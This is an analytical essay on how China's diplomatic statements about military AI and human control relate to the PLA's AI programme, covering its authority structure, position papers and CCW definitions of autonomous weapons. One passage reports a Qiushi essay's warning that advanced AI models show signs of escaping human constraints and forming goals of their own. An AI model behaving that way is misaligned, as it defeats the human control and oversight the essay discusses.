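# China's diplomacy on military AI and its military's AI programme: where the two conflict

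## Who speaks for China on military AI, and who builds it?

China is one of the world's two leading powers in artificial intelligence. Its diplomats argue at the United Nations that people must keep control of weapons that use AI, and that countries should not race to build them. Meanwhile, its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are under orders to bring AI into command posts, drones and weapons as fast as they can. Governments and analysts disagree about whether the two efforts contradict each other, partly because outsiders often do not know who in China has the authority to make which commitments.

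China's State Council Information Office addressed both efforts in one sentence of *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025). It wrote that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and, later in the same sentence, that China "advances its military intelligence" and builds modern forces. "Military intelligence" here most likely translates the Chinese term for putting AI into the armed forces, rather than meaning spying, because the passage is about AI and weapons.

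The document is a white paper, a formal statement of government policy. Morris, Gao and Cheng point out in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society newsletter, that it is China's first on arms control in twenty years and its third in all. They found a similar pairing in its nuclear pages, where the government presents a more capable arsenal as a condition of stability and sees no conflict with restraint. So the sentence about AI is probably deliberate.

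Beijing reconciles the sentence's two halves roughly by saying that a race needs a rival, whereas China builds to its own requirements. The white paper does name the practical needs of national defence and the state of China's own military development as yardsticks for the build-up. But it also names worldwide trends in military technology, and an army that sets its pace partly by what other armies are doing is at least somewhat like an army in a race. The source of the sentence also matters, because the State Council Information Office belongs to the government and the PLA does not.

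### Two chains of authority

China's army belongs to the Communist Party, whereas in most countries the army is a branch of the state. Chinese generals therefore answer to a different chain of authority than Chinese diplomats do.

China's diplomats report through the State Council, the country's cabinet. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, sets out that the State Council manages foreign affairs and concludes treaties, while the Foreign Ministry conducts diplomacy. The law also states that China opposes arms races. The ministry's Department of Arms Control, led by Director General Sun Xiaobo, deals with weapons. The ministry says the department organizes arms control policymaking and treaty negotiations, guides Chinese missions abroad, and relies on cooperation with other departments for compliance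 with those treaties.

People from this chain usually speak for China on military AI. Li Song, the ambassador for disarmament, submitted China's position paper on the subject to a UN weapons conference on 13 December 2021, according to Zhu (2021), *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a Tsinghua University report on the militarization of AI.

The general's chain of command runs through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Under the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the commission commands all the armed forces, sets military strategy, decides which weapons the forces will have, and appoints and disciplines their members. The law also prescribes a "Chairman responsibility system", which in practice gives Xi the final decision. The commission is formally both a Party body and a state body, but the Party holds the real authority.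 Article 21 of the law places the armed forces under the Party's leadership.

Chinese diplomats can commit the army to very little on their own authority. Under the foreign relations law, the Foreign Ministry guides and coordinates the foreign contacts of "other government departments and localities", which do not include the PLA. A separate article leaves military exchanges with other countries to the Central Military Commission. An arms control official in Beijing can write a statement about human control of weapons and deliver it in Geneva, but cannot order a PLA unit to change how it uses a drone or a PLA officer to attend a meeting on the subject.

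Gregory Allen, who had worked on AI strategy at the US Defense Department, argued in the 2022 commentary *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that China's Foreign Ministry cannot speak with authority for an army that stands outside the government. He therefore saw statements at the UN as no substitute for direct talks between the US and Chinese militaries, and said the PLA had refused to hold such talks on AI.

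Allen is right about the organisation, but the split between diplomats and the military can explain only part of the conflict. American diplomats do not command soldiers either, and the State and Defense Departments both answer to the president. In China both chains of command lead to Xi, who is head of state, leader of the Party and chairman of the commission. Chinese law also provides for coordination at lower levels. The foreign relations law gives a central leading body the job of coordinating all foreign policy, and the defence law requires the State Council and the commission to set up a mechanism for settling major defence questions together. It is hard to judge from outside how well any of this works for AI. The split can explain why a diplomat might not know what the army is buying, but it is a much weaker explanation for a contradiction that lasts for years under one leader.

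A promise from Xi is therefore worth more than one from an ambassador. In May 2026 the Chinese and American heads of state met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre. The centre describes the dialogue as intergovernmental. The PLA is not part of the government, so this description leaves open whether its officers will take part.

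A treaty would bind the army through the law. The State Council would conclude it, the legislature would ratify it, and the defence law requires the armed forces to obey the law. A position paper like the one Li Song submitted needs no ratification and places no legal duty on the army.

Despite its name, the Ministry of National Defense does not command the PLA, and it is very different from the Pentagon. Foreigners mostly encounter it through its spokesmen. In December 2025, for instance, Morris and colleagues quoted them on a joint bomber patrol with Russia and on Washington's new security strategy. The spokesmen's statements are much better evidence of what the military wants the world to hear than of what it is building.

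### A commission of two

The Central Military Commission, at the top of the military chain of command, used to have seven members. On 28 August 2026 China removed two generals, Liu Zhenli and the second-in-command, Zhang Youxia, from the state version of the commission. That left two active members, one of them Xi, AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported. The official grounds were disloyalty and corruption, and the Politburo, the Party's top governing body, expelled both men from the Party and the army, according to Ruberry's *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (2026).

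The survivor is General Zhang Shengmin, who also oversees military discipline. At a meeting in late October, the Party raised him to the Politburo, which had had no PLA member since the earlier removals (Wu, 2026, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*). Wright (2026), in *China's Military Purges Accelerate*, describes him as the man who led the purge, drawing on a New York Times report of 13 November. The October meeting also dealt with the expulsion of 33 people from the Party, including 24 full members of its Central Committee, a count that covers the Party elite as a whole (Caixin, 2026, *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员*). Lower down, new full generals have taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seem to hold many other senior posts, CNA reported in August (2026, *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild*).

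The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) sums up the usual reading, which is that Xi's control is firmer and the army's readiness for war more doubtful. The reporting is about loyalty, graft and readiness, so anything it implies for AI is inference. It seems fairly safe to infer that, with so few people left between Xi and the forces, the AI programme is now harder to attribute to generals acting on their own. More speculatively, foreign governments will struggle to find a senior Chinese officer with both the authority and the courage to discuss military AI.

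### The builders

The commission decides what weapons the forces need, but under the defence law the State Council leads defence research and production, in collaboration with the commission. The companies that do the work therefore answer to the government and sell to the Party's army.

The biggest builders of China's military AI are state-owned arms groups, including China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which has worked on drone swarms. Private firms, many of them young, sell the PLA software, sensors and small unmanned vehicles. The PLA also has its own research institutions, such as the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences. Some civilian universities do military research as well.

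*Military-civil fusion* is the state policy that ties these groups together. It brings civilian firms, universities and technology into defence work, and transfers military technology to the civilian sector. The defence law lists civil-military integration among the principles of the arms industry and calls for using the strengths of the whole of society to develop defence technology. A Chinese company that makes delivery drones or face-recognition software may also have a military customer, and this will not be clear from its name. The law also obliges anyone who takes a military order to keep defence secrets, so outsiders have to rely on what the PLA and its suppliers choose to publish, advertise or parade, and on leaks.

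### What the words mean

The PLA calls the change it is trying to make *intelligentization* (智能化, roughly "making intelligent"). Chinese military writers see it as the latest step in a sequence in which armies first acquired engines and armour, then linked everything through networks, and are now building AI and autonomy into the whole. Yuan, in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes the present step as a move from forces that depend on information and networks to forces driven by AI and automation. The term covers much more than weapons, including, for example, software that predicts when a truck will break down.

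An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The usual term in UN papers is lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The definition depends on what the machine does after activation, which is often impossible to see from the outside. A *loitering munition*, for example, is a drone that waits over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. An operator may watch the video and approve the dive, or software may recognize something that looks like a tank and attack it, and both versions can use the same airframe. Chinese and Pakistani troops used loitering munitions and drone swarms in a joint exercise in December 2025. Morris and colleagues listed the equipment and the missions, but such a list cannot show whether a person or a program picked the targets.

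A *decision-support system* sorts information, proposes targets or recommends a course of action, and a commander decides what to do. The system does not fire weapons, and by the definition above it is not an autonomous weapon, however much the commander relies on it. An officer who has a few seconds for each of several hundred proposed targets is formally part of the decision, but it would be odd to say he makes it the way an officer with a map and an hour would.

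*Human control* is the requirement that people direct a weapon and can stop it. Nearly every government says it supports this requirement, but their wording varies widely.

States argue over these words mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as booby-traps and blinding lasers because they cause needless suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. China is a party to the treaty and takes part in its expert group on autonomous weapons. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up a result that all the others want.

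### Three ways to conflict with a promise

People who say China's diplomacy "conflicts" with its military's AI programme can mean different things, and much of the argument is confused because they do not say which.

They may mean a *breach*, an act that the wording of the promise forbids. For example, a state would be in breach if it promised never to field a weapon that its soldiers cannot stop, and then fielded one. To show a breach, a critic needs the exact wording of the promise and solid proof of the act, and that proof is very hard to get for weapons whose crucial part is software.

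They may mean a *loophole*, an act that the wording of a commitment allows but that defeats its stated purpose. For example, a state could support a ban on autonomous weapons but define them so narrowly that the ban would cover no weapon anyone plans to build. The state would not have lied, but whether it had acted in bad faith would depend on what the commitment was for, and the two sides will usually disagree about that.

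Or they may mean *pressure*, an incentive that would make the promise harder to keep, whether or not anyone has broken it. An army that wants to act faster than its enemy is under this kind of pressure, because every pause for a human decision slows it down, but it may still keep its promise. Pressure is the easiest of these to demonstrate, since military writings and budgets are full of evidence for it, but it is the weakest evidence of how an army behaves. The American armed forces face it too, as do any others that expect to fight an opponent with fast machines.

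## What has Beijing promised about AI in war?

China has made few promises about military AI that it could be accused of breaking. Chinese officials have addressed the subject repeatedly since 2021, but they wrote most of their texts as advice to all countries, and only a few sentences are about what China itself will do. None of the texts is a treaty. The State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper lists the arms control treaties China has joined, and none of them is on AI. The closest is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but none of its protocols deals with AI.

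### The 2021 position paper

The earliest text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), is still the most detailed, though it has fewer than a thousand words. Xinhua reported that Li Song called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. It has a preamble and eight paragraphs of requests, most of them about what "countries need to" do.

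On strategy, the ministry asked countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", but it did not define "absolute". Armies buy new weapons to gain some advantage, so the clause must refer to something larger, perhaps a lead so great that an opponent could no longer defend itself. Chinese officials also tend to use such language about the United States. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo accused Washington of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" through its nuclear alliances, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). A country that believes it is catching up could build AI weapons for many years without thinking it was close to an absolute advantage.

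The ministry also assumed that countries would keep "developing advanced weapon systems" and strengthening their legitimate defences. It asked only that they never use military AI "as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". Critics who quote the 2021 paper as a promise not to build AI weapons have misread it.

The most important clause for autonomous weapons comes under "technological security". The ministry wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries must make efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". Countries must therefore keep these weapons under human control, but need only try to make them stoppable. The weaker requirement is much easier to test, because an inspector could check whether a drone obeys an order to break off its attack, and whether it still does so when its radio link is jammed. "Control" might mean that a person chooses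 each target, or only that a person launched the weapon. The ministry did not explain which it meant or which weapons are "relevant", though China has described in other papers the autonomous weapons it finds unacceptable.

The ministry asked countries to "enhance self-restraint" in research, which leaves each country to judge itself, and it named no research they should give up. It wanted "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, with allowance for the combat environment and the type of weapon. An army could fairly read that as permission for less human involvement in, say, a missile-defence system, whose operators have seconds to react. The ministry also wanted humans to be "the final subject of responsibility", which means somebody has to answer for what a weapon does, but an officer can be answerable for a decision he did not make himself.

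The paper contains two ideas for managing risk that recur in later texts. The first is "tiered and categorized regulation", which means sorting systems by how dangerous they are and setting stricter rules for the more dangerous ones, though the ministry did not propose any tiers. The second is to avoid "the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". This limits when such technologies are used, so an army could still field a dangerous one once it considered the technology ready.

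The remaining clauses concern humanitarian law, civilian casualties, a future international regime for military AI and the rights of developing countries. The ministry also objected to "man-made barriers" in science and technology, a complaint that fits American export controls. In one short sentence, it asked countries to restrict "the military use of AI data". This would have had considerable practical effect in China, presumably by restricting an army that draws on civilian companies under military-civil fusion. But the sentence is vague, and China's later texts on military AI do not repeat it.

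### An ethics paper and a presidential initiative

China submitted another paper, this time on AI ethics, to a CCW meeting on 16 November 2022, as Wang (2022) reported in the China Daily article *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) mostly covers civilian issues, including personal data, biased algorithms and public education. It mentions the military only when it refers back to the 2021 paper.

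Even so, its demands are more concrete in one way. China wrote that governments should "require R&D entities" to avoid premature use of risky technologies and to keep AI under human control. Such a requirement gives a particular body a task, and outsiders can ask to see the resulting order. It is less clear whether the requirement applies to the PLA. China chose a weapons conference for the paper, so excluding arms laboratories altogether would be strange. But the duty falls on "governments", and in China the government does not command the army's own research institutes.

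In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Xi's name ought to give the initiative some weight with the PLA, but only one sentence in it is about military AI. That sentence calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military research, development and use, which is so vague that it places little restriction on the PLA. The initiative also says AI should always remain under human control, but in a passage about trustworthy AI in general.

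The proposals are also presented as suggestions. The ministry introduced them with "we would like to suggest", and China (2023) sent the text to the UN Secretary-General with a covering letter offering it for his reference. Circulating a text at the UN makes it an official document but does not oblige anyone, including China, to follow it.

Two spokesmen for China's Ministry of National Defense have repeated the diplomats' call for human control of military AI, though neither announced an order to the troops. Wu Qian was asked on 30 November 2023 about a possible agreement with the United States to limit military AI. He cited the initiative and the earlier papers, and said China wanted to ensure that the relevant weapons stay under human control forever, according to the PLA's news website. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that his colleague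 Jiang Bin said much the same in March 2026, when asked about American pressure on technology companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI.

### What China dropped, and what came back

By 2025 China was writing about military AI more often, but usually in less detail. In April the Foreign Ministry sent the UN its views under a General Assembly resolution on the subject. Its submission, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), keeps the clauses on absolute advantage, human control and tiered regulation but has nothing on suspending a weapon, self-restraint in research or premature use. The ministry added language about human dignity and human rights, and asked countries to improve their domestic laws. It also added the qualification that countries should reduce risks "while not hindering innovation and peaceful uses of technologies".

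In October 2025, China again urged countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The statement also supported negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but only "when the conditions are mature".

The white paper that followed on 27 November is China's first to give emerging technologies their own chapter, as Jiang points out in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) reads the wider agenda as a sign that Beijing wants to shape the rules in these fields. However, the part on military AI is only four paragraphs long, and human control is the only one of the 2021 paper's main clauses it keeps.

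China's State Council Information Office also said that human control is meant "to prevent unauthorized actions", a purpose the 2021 paper does not mention. This suggests that control means keeping weapons within a commander's orders. If an officer authorizes a drone to find and destroy any tank in a valley, the drone can choose which tanks to attack without doing anything unauthorized. The white paper also includes a broader statement, similar to an argument Mao Zedong made in the 1930s, that human beings and not weapons should decide the outcome of a war. A weapons designer would get little guidance from that statement.

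China's working paper for the CCW, from the same date, has one paragraph on military AI (China, 2025). It covers peace, humanitarian law and reducing civilian casualties but does not mention human control, although the CCW is where states discuss autonomous weapons.

The table shows which of the 2021 clauses appear in each text. "General" means the text applies the idea to AI as a whole without mentioning weapons. The white paper's row covers its part on military AI, and the last row relies on press reports of Sun Xiaobo's speech.

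| Text | No absolute advantage | Human control | Suspension at any time | Restraint in research | Tiered regulation | No premature use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, Dec 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethics paper, Nov 2022 | No | General | No | General | General | General |
| Xi's initiative, Oct 2023 | No | General | No | No | General | No |
| UN submission, Apr 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
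| UN statement, Oct 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| White paper, Nov 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CCW working paper, Nov 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| UN speech, Oct 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The gaps may not reflect a change in China's position, because the documents differ in length and purpose. The CCW working paper, for example, is mostly about landmines and the treaty's general business. Both it and the white paper cite the 2021 position paper as China's proposal, so a Chinese diplomat could truthfully say that Beijing has withdrawn nothing. When a clause disappears from one text and returns in the next, as the one on absolute advantage did, it was most likely cut to shorten a speech.

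The clause on suspension, in which China asked for weapons that people can stop at any time, is harder to explain this way. It is missing from every later text in the table, and the warning about premature use is missing from those after 2022. These two clauses are among those that would most hinder an army trying to field autonomous drones quickly. Their omission could be a coincidence, and no Chinese official appears to have explained it.

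### Promises about China itself

China has promised very little about its own conduct, because it addressed most of the duties it proposed to all countries. Its clearest commitment is the statement in the white paper that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The State Council Information Office also wrote there that China takes "necessary measures" against the spread of risky technology and strengthens military education on AI ethics and safety. It wrote that it is necessary to establish a quality control system and a risk response mechanism, which leaves it unclear whether the PLA has them yet. In the 2021 paper, the Foreign Ministry wrote "We oppose" once, about using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, but this is a little weaker than promising not to do it.

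China has made much firmer promises about nuclear weapons and arms exports than about military AI. In the same white paper, China's State Council Information Office wrote that China "unconditionally undertakes" not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, and that it "undertakes not to sell weapons to entities with no governmental authorization". None of the texts in the table contains a comparable promise about AI, such as never to field a weapon that China's soldiers cannot stop.

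China's wording has a reasonable defence. A diplomat who proposes rules to a conference naturally addresses all its members, and "especially major countries" plainly includes China. It would also be unusual for one power to bind itself in detail while its rivals stayed free. So a PLA weapon that nobody could control would certainly expose China to a charge of hypocrisy, but it would be harder to show a breach, because Beijing could reply that it had proposed a rule for all countries and that not every country had yet accepted it.

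Chinese officials may also value declarations more than their critics do. Rust (2025) explains in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that Beijing regards openness about intentions and policies as the most important kind of nuclear transparency, and resists calls to reveal more about its nuclear forces. If officials think about AI the same way, they may see "does not and will not" as a substantial assurance, even though foreign defence ministries cannot check it.

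### The civilian agreements

China's most ambitious AI diplomacy is about civilian uses. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which a conference in Shanghai issued that July, has thirteen points on subjects such as data centres, energy, technical standards and help for poorer countries. None mentions military use. The point on safety calls for tiered management and emergency response, ideas that also appear in the military texts, but does not apply them to armies.

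A year later China turned part of this programme into an institution. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founding members, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. By September China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, was describing WAICO as already in existence and saying it would welcome more members. Neither Fu nor the reports of the signing gave a date for the agreement to enter into force.

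WAICO's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and Xinhua's summary of the agreement includes no military purpose. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. If so, WAICO seems to have dropped the initiative's one sentence on military AI.

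The European Union's AI Act also exempts military systems, so this exclusion is not unique to China. But it means China's record on civilian AI is limited evidence of what it will accept on military AI. China could sign up every country to WAICO without accepting any new limit on the PLA, and a new Chinese combat drone would not violate the organization's stated aims.

### The record in 2026

Chinese diplomats do not expect armies to give up AI. Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that its military use had become an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Shen also asked for weapons to stay under human control "at all times". Beijing calls this combination "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Li Chijiang, another Chinese arms control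 official, had presented the concept at a summit in Spain in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

At the Security Council on 23 September, Fu Cong went slightly further than the usual wording. He said countries should ensure that humans always hold the final power of decision, according to Xinhua's Chinese report, carried on the PLA's news website. The 2021 paper makes humans ultimately responsible, which could still allow a machine to choose. Fu's wording sounds more demanding, though he did not specify whether he meant the decision to attack a particular target or to begin an operation.

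Sun Xiaobo gave the fullest recent statement on 8 October, at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. His four principles, in China Daily's summary, were human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. He also repeated the clause on absolute advantage, but it reads differently in English and Chinese. China Daily reported him as saying that "countries" should not use AI to seek absolute superiority. In Xinhua's Chinese report, the sentence has no subject and follows one about the kind of military AI that China favours developing, so a reader could take it as a pledge by China or as a principle for all states. If Beijing meant it as a pledge, it would be among the strongest China has made on military AI. Beijing could easily remove the doubt by adding a subject.

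The starkest warning came from the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. On 16 November 2026 it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide, under the byline Qing Yuan. The passage on military AI closely resembles foreign criticism of intelligentization. Qing wrote that autonomous combat platforms are entering service faster and that AI command systems are compressing the time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could very easily escalate a conflict. Qing added that international law fits autonomous weapons poorly and leaves unclear who is guilty of war crimes. The essay does not identify the armies concerned, and it blames unnamed countries that form exclusive blocs and restrict exports for the lack of cooperation on military AI.

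Qing then warned that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints and might develop goals of their own that threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. But the journal's website republished the warnings, including the military lines, on 27 November.

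Qing's essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* does not commit the PLA to anything, but officials are supposed to read the journal, so it is hard to argue that China's leaders have not heard of the dangers. The remedies are much milder than the warnings. Qing repeats that AI must always stay under human control and proposes a long-term dialogue on limiting autonomous weapons, but advises governments to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

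## What would these promises forbid, and what holds the military to them?

China's calls for human control leave open which weapons it would ban, a question its diplomats took up in a series of papers for the CCW. In 2016 they asked for a treaty but did not define the weapons it would cover. By 2022 their definition was so narrow that it is hard to name a weapon, built or planned, that would meet it.

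### A ban on use, but not on building

Of these papers, China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) expresses the most concern about the machines themselves. China doubted that an autonomous weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, and stated outright that it could not make "proportionate decisions", which weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain. International humanitarian law, the body of law on conduct in war, requires armies to do both. China added that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what the weapon did, and that these weapons would make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent.

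China proposed a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. States agreed the laser protocol in 1995. It bans the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently and their transfer to anyone, but not their development or production. A treaty on the same pattern would forbid militaries to use autonomous weapons but would still allow states to develop and make them.

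China also insisted that states first agree on what an autonomous weapon is, including how much autonomy counts, how such a weapon differs from an automatic or remote-controlled one, and what exactly the human has to do. China dismissed "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners for a ban prefer, as too vague to describe the human's role. Chinese officials have since used "human control" in many of their own statements, usually without the strict definition they asked for in 2016.

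China's April 2018 paper defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) compares it with the earlier paper. China had also dropped its support for a protocol and warned against any "prejudged outcome" that might hold back the development of AI.

A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation seemed to change course again when it announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants such weapons prohibited, added China to its list of supporters but asked the delegation how far the ban would go. The delegation replied that it meant use only. In *Report on Activities*, the campaign's account of the meeting, Wareham (2018) states that China did not support a ban on development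 or production.

Kania noted that on the same day, the PLA's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. In his CSIS commentary, Allen saw a gap between China's words and actions, because Chinese companies were building and exporting weapons they advertised as autonomous. But this did not breach China's position, which opposed only the use of such weapons and so left a loophole for building them.

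Banning only the use of a weapon still leaves a large loophole. A weapon that an army has already designed, tested and stored is ready on the first day of a war, when a promise not to use it would be hardest to keep. One practical reason to draw the line at use is that inspectors would struggle to tell a laboratory working on an autonomous weapon from one working on a delivery drone, whereas use at least leaves wreckage to examine.

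### The five features

In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the diplomats divided autonomous weapons into an unacceptable class, which states should prohibit, and an acceptable class, which they should regulate. They gave the unacceptable class these basic characteristics:

- It is lethal, with a large enough charge and the means to deliver it.
- It is autonomous, in the sense that no human intervenes or exercises control at any point during the task.
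- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims indiscriminately, whatever the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It evolves, learning from its surroundings and extending its abilities further than people expected.

The passage Kania quotes from the 2018 paper lists the same features in nearly the same words, but there they defined all lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked any one of them did not count as an autonomous weapon. In 2022 China moved some way towards its critics by using the list only for the unacceptable class and accepting that states should regulate other autonomous weapons too.

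It is unclear which weapons fall into the unacceptable class. China wrote that its characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five, which could mean that a weapon needs all five and perhaps others, or that the five are examples and some other fault might also make a weapon unacceptable. In the next paragraph, China suggested a legal ban, again modelled on the laser protocol, on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". It did not explain what should happen to a weapon with three or four, or whether the ban would now extend to development.

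China may have intended the list as a first draft, since it invited more specific criteria for judging autonomy and evolution and wrote that its two classes should not hamper further talks about the definition. But China has not revised the list. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, found in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that Beijing kept the same threshold through the 2025 talks. China's *Working paper* (2025), sent to the CCW that November, contains no new definition either.

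The conditions for the acceptable class are more demanding. Such a weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control. China said this means that people can reliably manage the weapon and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the basic principles of humanitarian law. The 2021 position paper had treated the ability to suspend a weapon as a goal, but here it is a condition for the weapon to be acceptable.

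### Three weapons put to the test

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition that searches a valley, identifies a tank and attacks it without human approval, though an operator can call it back until it strikes. The munition is lethal. It may or may not be autonomous in China's sense, because no one selected the tank, but someone chose the valley and could have intervened. It lacks the other features, since the operator can stop it, it attacks only tanks, and its software does not change after the engineers finish it.

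The ban would not apply to this munition, which would probably also count as acceptable if it recognizes tanks reliably and its attacks do not cause excessive harm to nearby civilians. China did not explicitly require anyone to monitor it. An operator in charge of fifty such munitions could stop any of them but would have very little chance of knowing when to.

Now suppose the enemy jams the radio link. The munition continues on its own, still limited to tanks in the valley. Nobody can stop it, but it is not indiscriminate and it does not learn. It has at most three of the five features, so the ban does not cover it. It does not count as acceptable either, because people cannot suspend it. China proposed no rule for such a weapon, since its ban covers only unacceptable weapons and its advice on regulation covers only acceptable ones.

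The gap matters because armies routinely jam each other's drones, and a main reason to let a drone find its own target is so that it can keep working when jammed. A Chinese official might reply that a munition is acceptable as long as it was designed to be stoppable, but then the condition would mean little in battle. China could instead require munitions to crash harmlessly when they lose contact. The words "at any time" favour this stricter rule, but it would be a sacrifice for an army, because an enemy could then defeat the munition by jamming it.

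China also asked the expert group to distinguish weapons that attack equipment from those that attack people, and defensive weapons from offensive ones. It might therefore be more lenient towards a munition that attacks only tanks, but it proposed no rule based on either distinction.

A reconnaissance drone that finds targets and sends their positions to a gun crew is even further from the ban, because it carries no explosive and the crew decides whether to fire. China wrote that a highly autonomous system raises no humanitarian concern if its autonomy plays no part in the "killing chain", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack, and it gave reconnaissance drones as the example. But two paragraphs later it listed observation as the first step in that chain. A drone that identifies a vehicle as hostile and reports it to the gun crew performs that step, and arguably makes part of the decision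 too.

How much the gun crew decides depends on how long it looks at each target. Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that operators of Israel's Lavender system, which proposed people as targets in Gaza, often spent only twenty seconds on each person before authorizing a strike. China's definition would not have covered Lavender, because it was software without a payload of its own. A decision-support system in a PLA command post would be excluded for the same reason.

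| | Munition with a working link | Same munition, link jammed | Reconnaissance drone serving a gun crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal payload | Yes | Yes | No |
| No human involvement in the whole task | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | No |
| Indiscriminate | No | No | No |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | No |
| Within China's proposed ban | No | No | No |
| Meets China's conditions for an acceptable weapon | Probably | No | China does not treat it as an autonomous weapon |

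### A ban on weapons nobody wants?

Kania noticed in 2018 how narrow the definition was. It would have excluded a system with even slight human involvement and some ability to tell targets apart, as well as one with a shutdown mechanism for malfunctions. Kania argued that a ban on the weapons it did cover could be symbolic, while implicitly legitimizing everything else. Mako makes much the same criticism of the 2022 version, and adds that Beijing is developing many of the capabilities that version excludes. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, likewise found that China supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of the weapons.

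The critics could go further and argue that most of what China offers to ban is already illegal or useless. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so no army could lawfully use a weapon that kills regardless of its target. Commanders would have little use for a machine that they could not stop, that attacked whatever it met and that changed unpredictably, because it would endanger their own troops.

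The PLA's own definition is much broader. Kania quotes its dictionary of military terms, which in 2011 described an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The munition in the valley easily fits that description. China therefore had a broader definition available when it wrote the narrow one, though the difference is not hypocrisy in itself, because a dictionary and a treaty have different purposes.

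China defends its approach first on negotiating grounds. In 2022 it argued that the technologies also have civilian uses, so widening the subject always brings more objections and makes an agreement less likely. It also argued that a weapon can be autonomous at some links in the kill chain without being indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions could therefore weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their peaceful use of the technology. For example, warships need missile defences that select their own targets because sailors may have no time to approve each shot, and a ban on every such weapon would take those defences away. The laser protocol is narrow too, and does not cover the many military lasers that were not designed to blind people.

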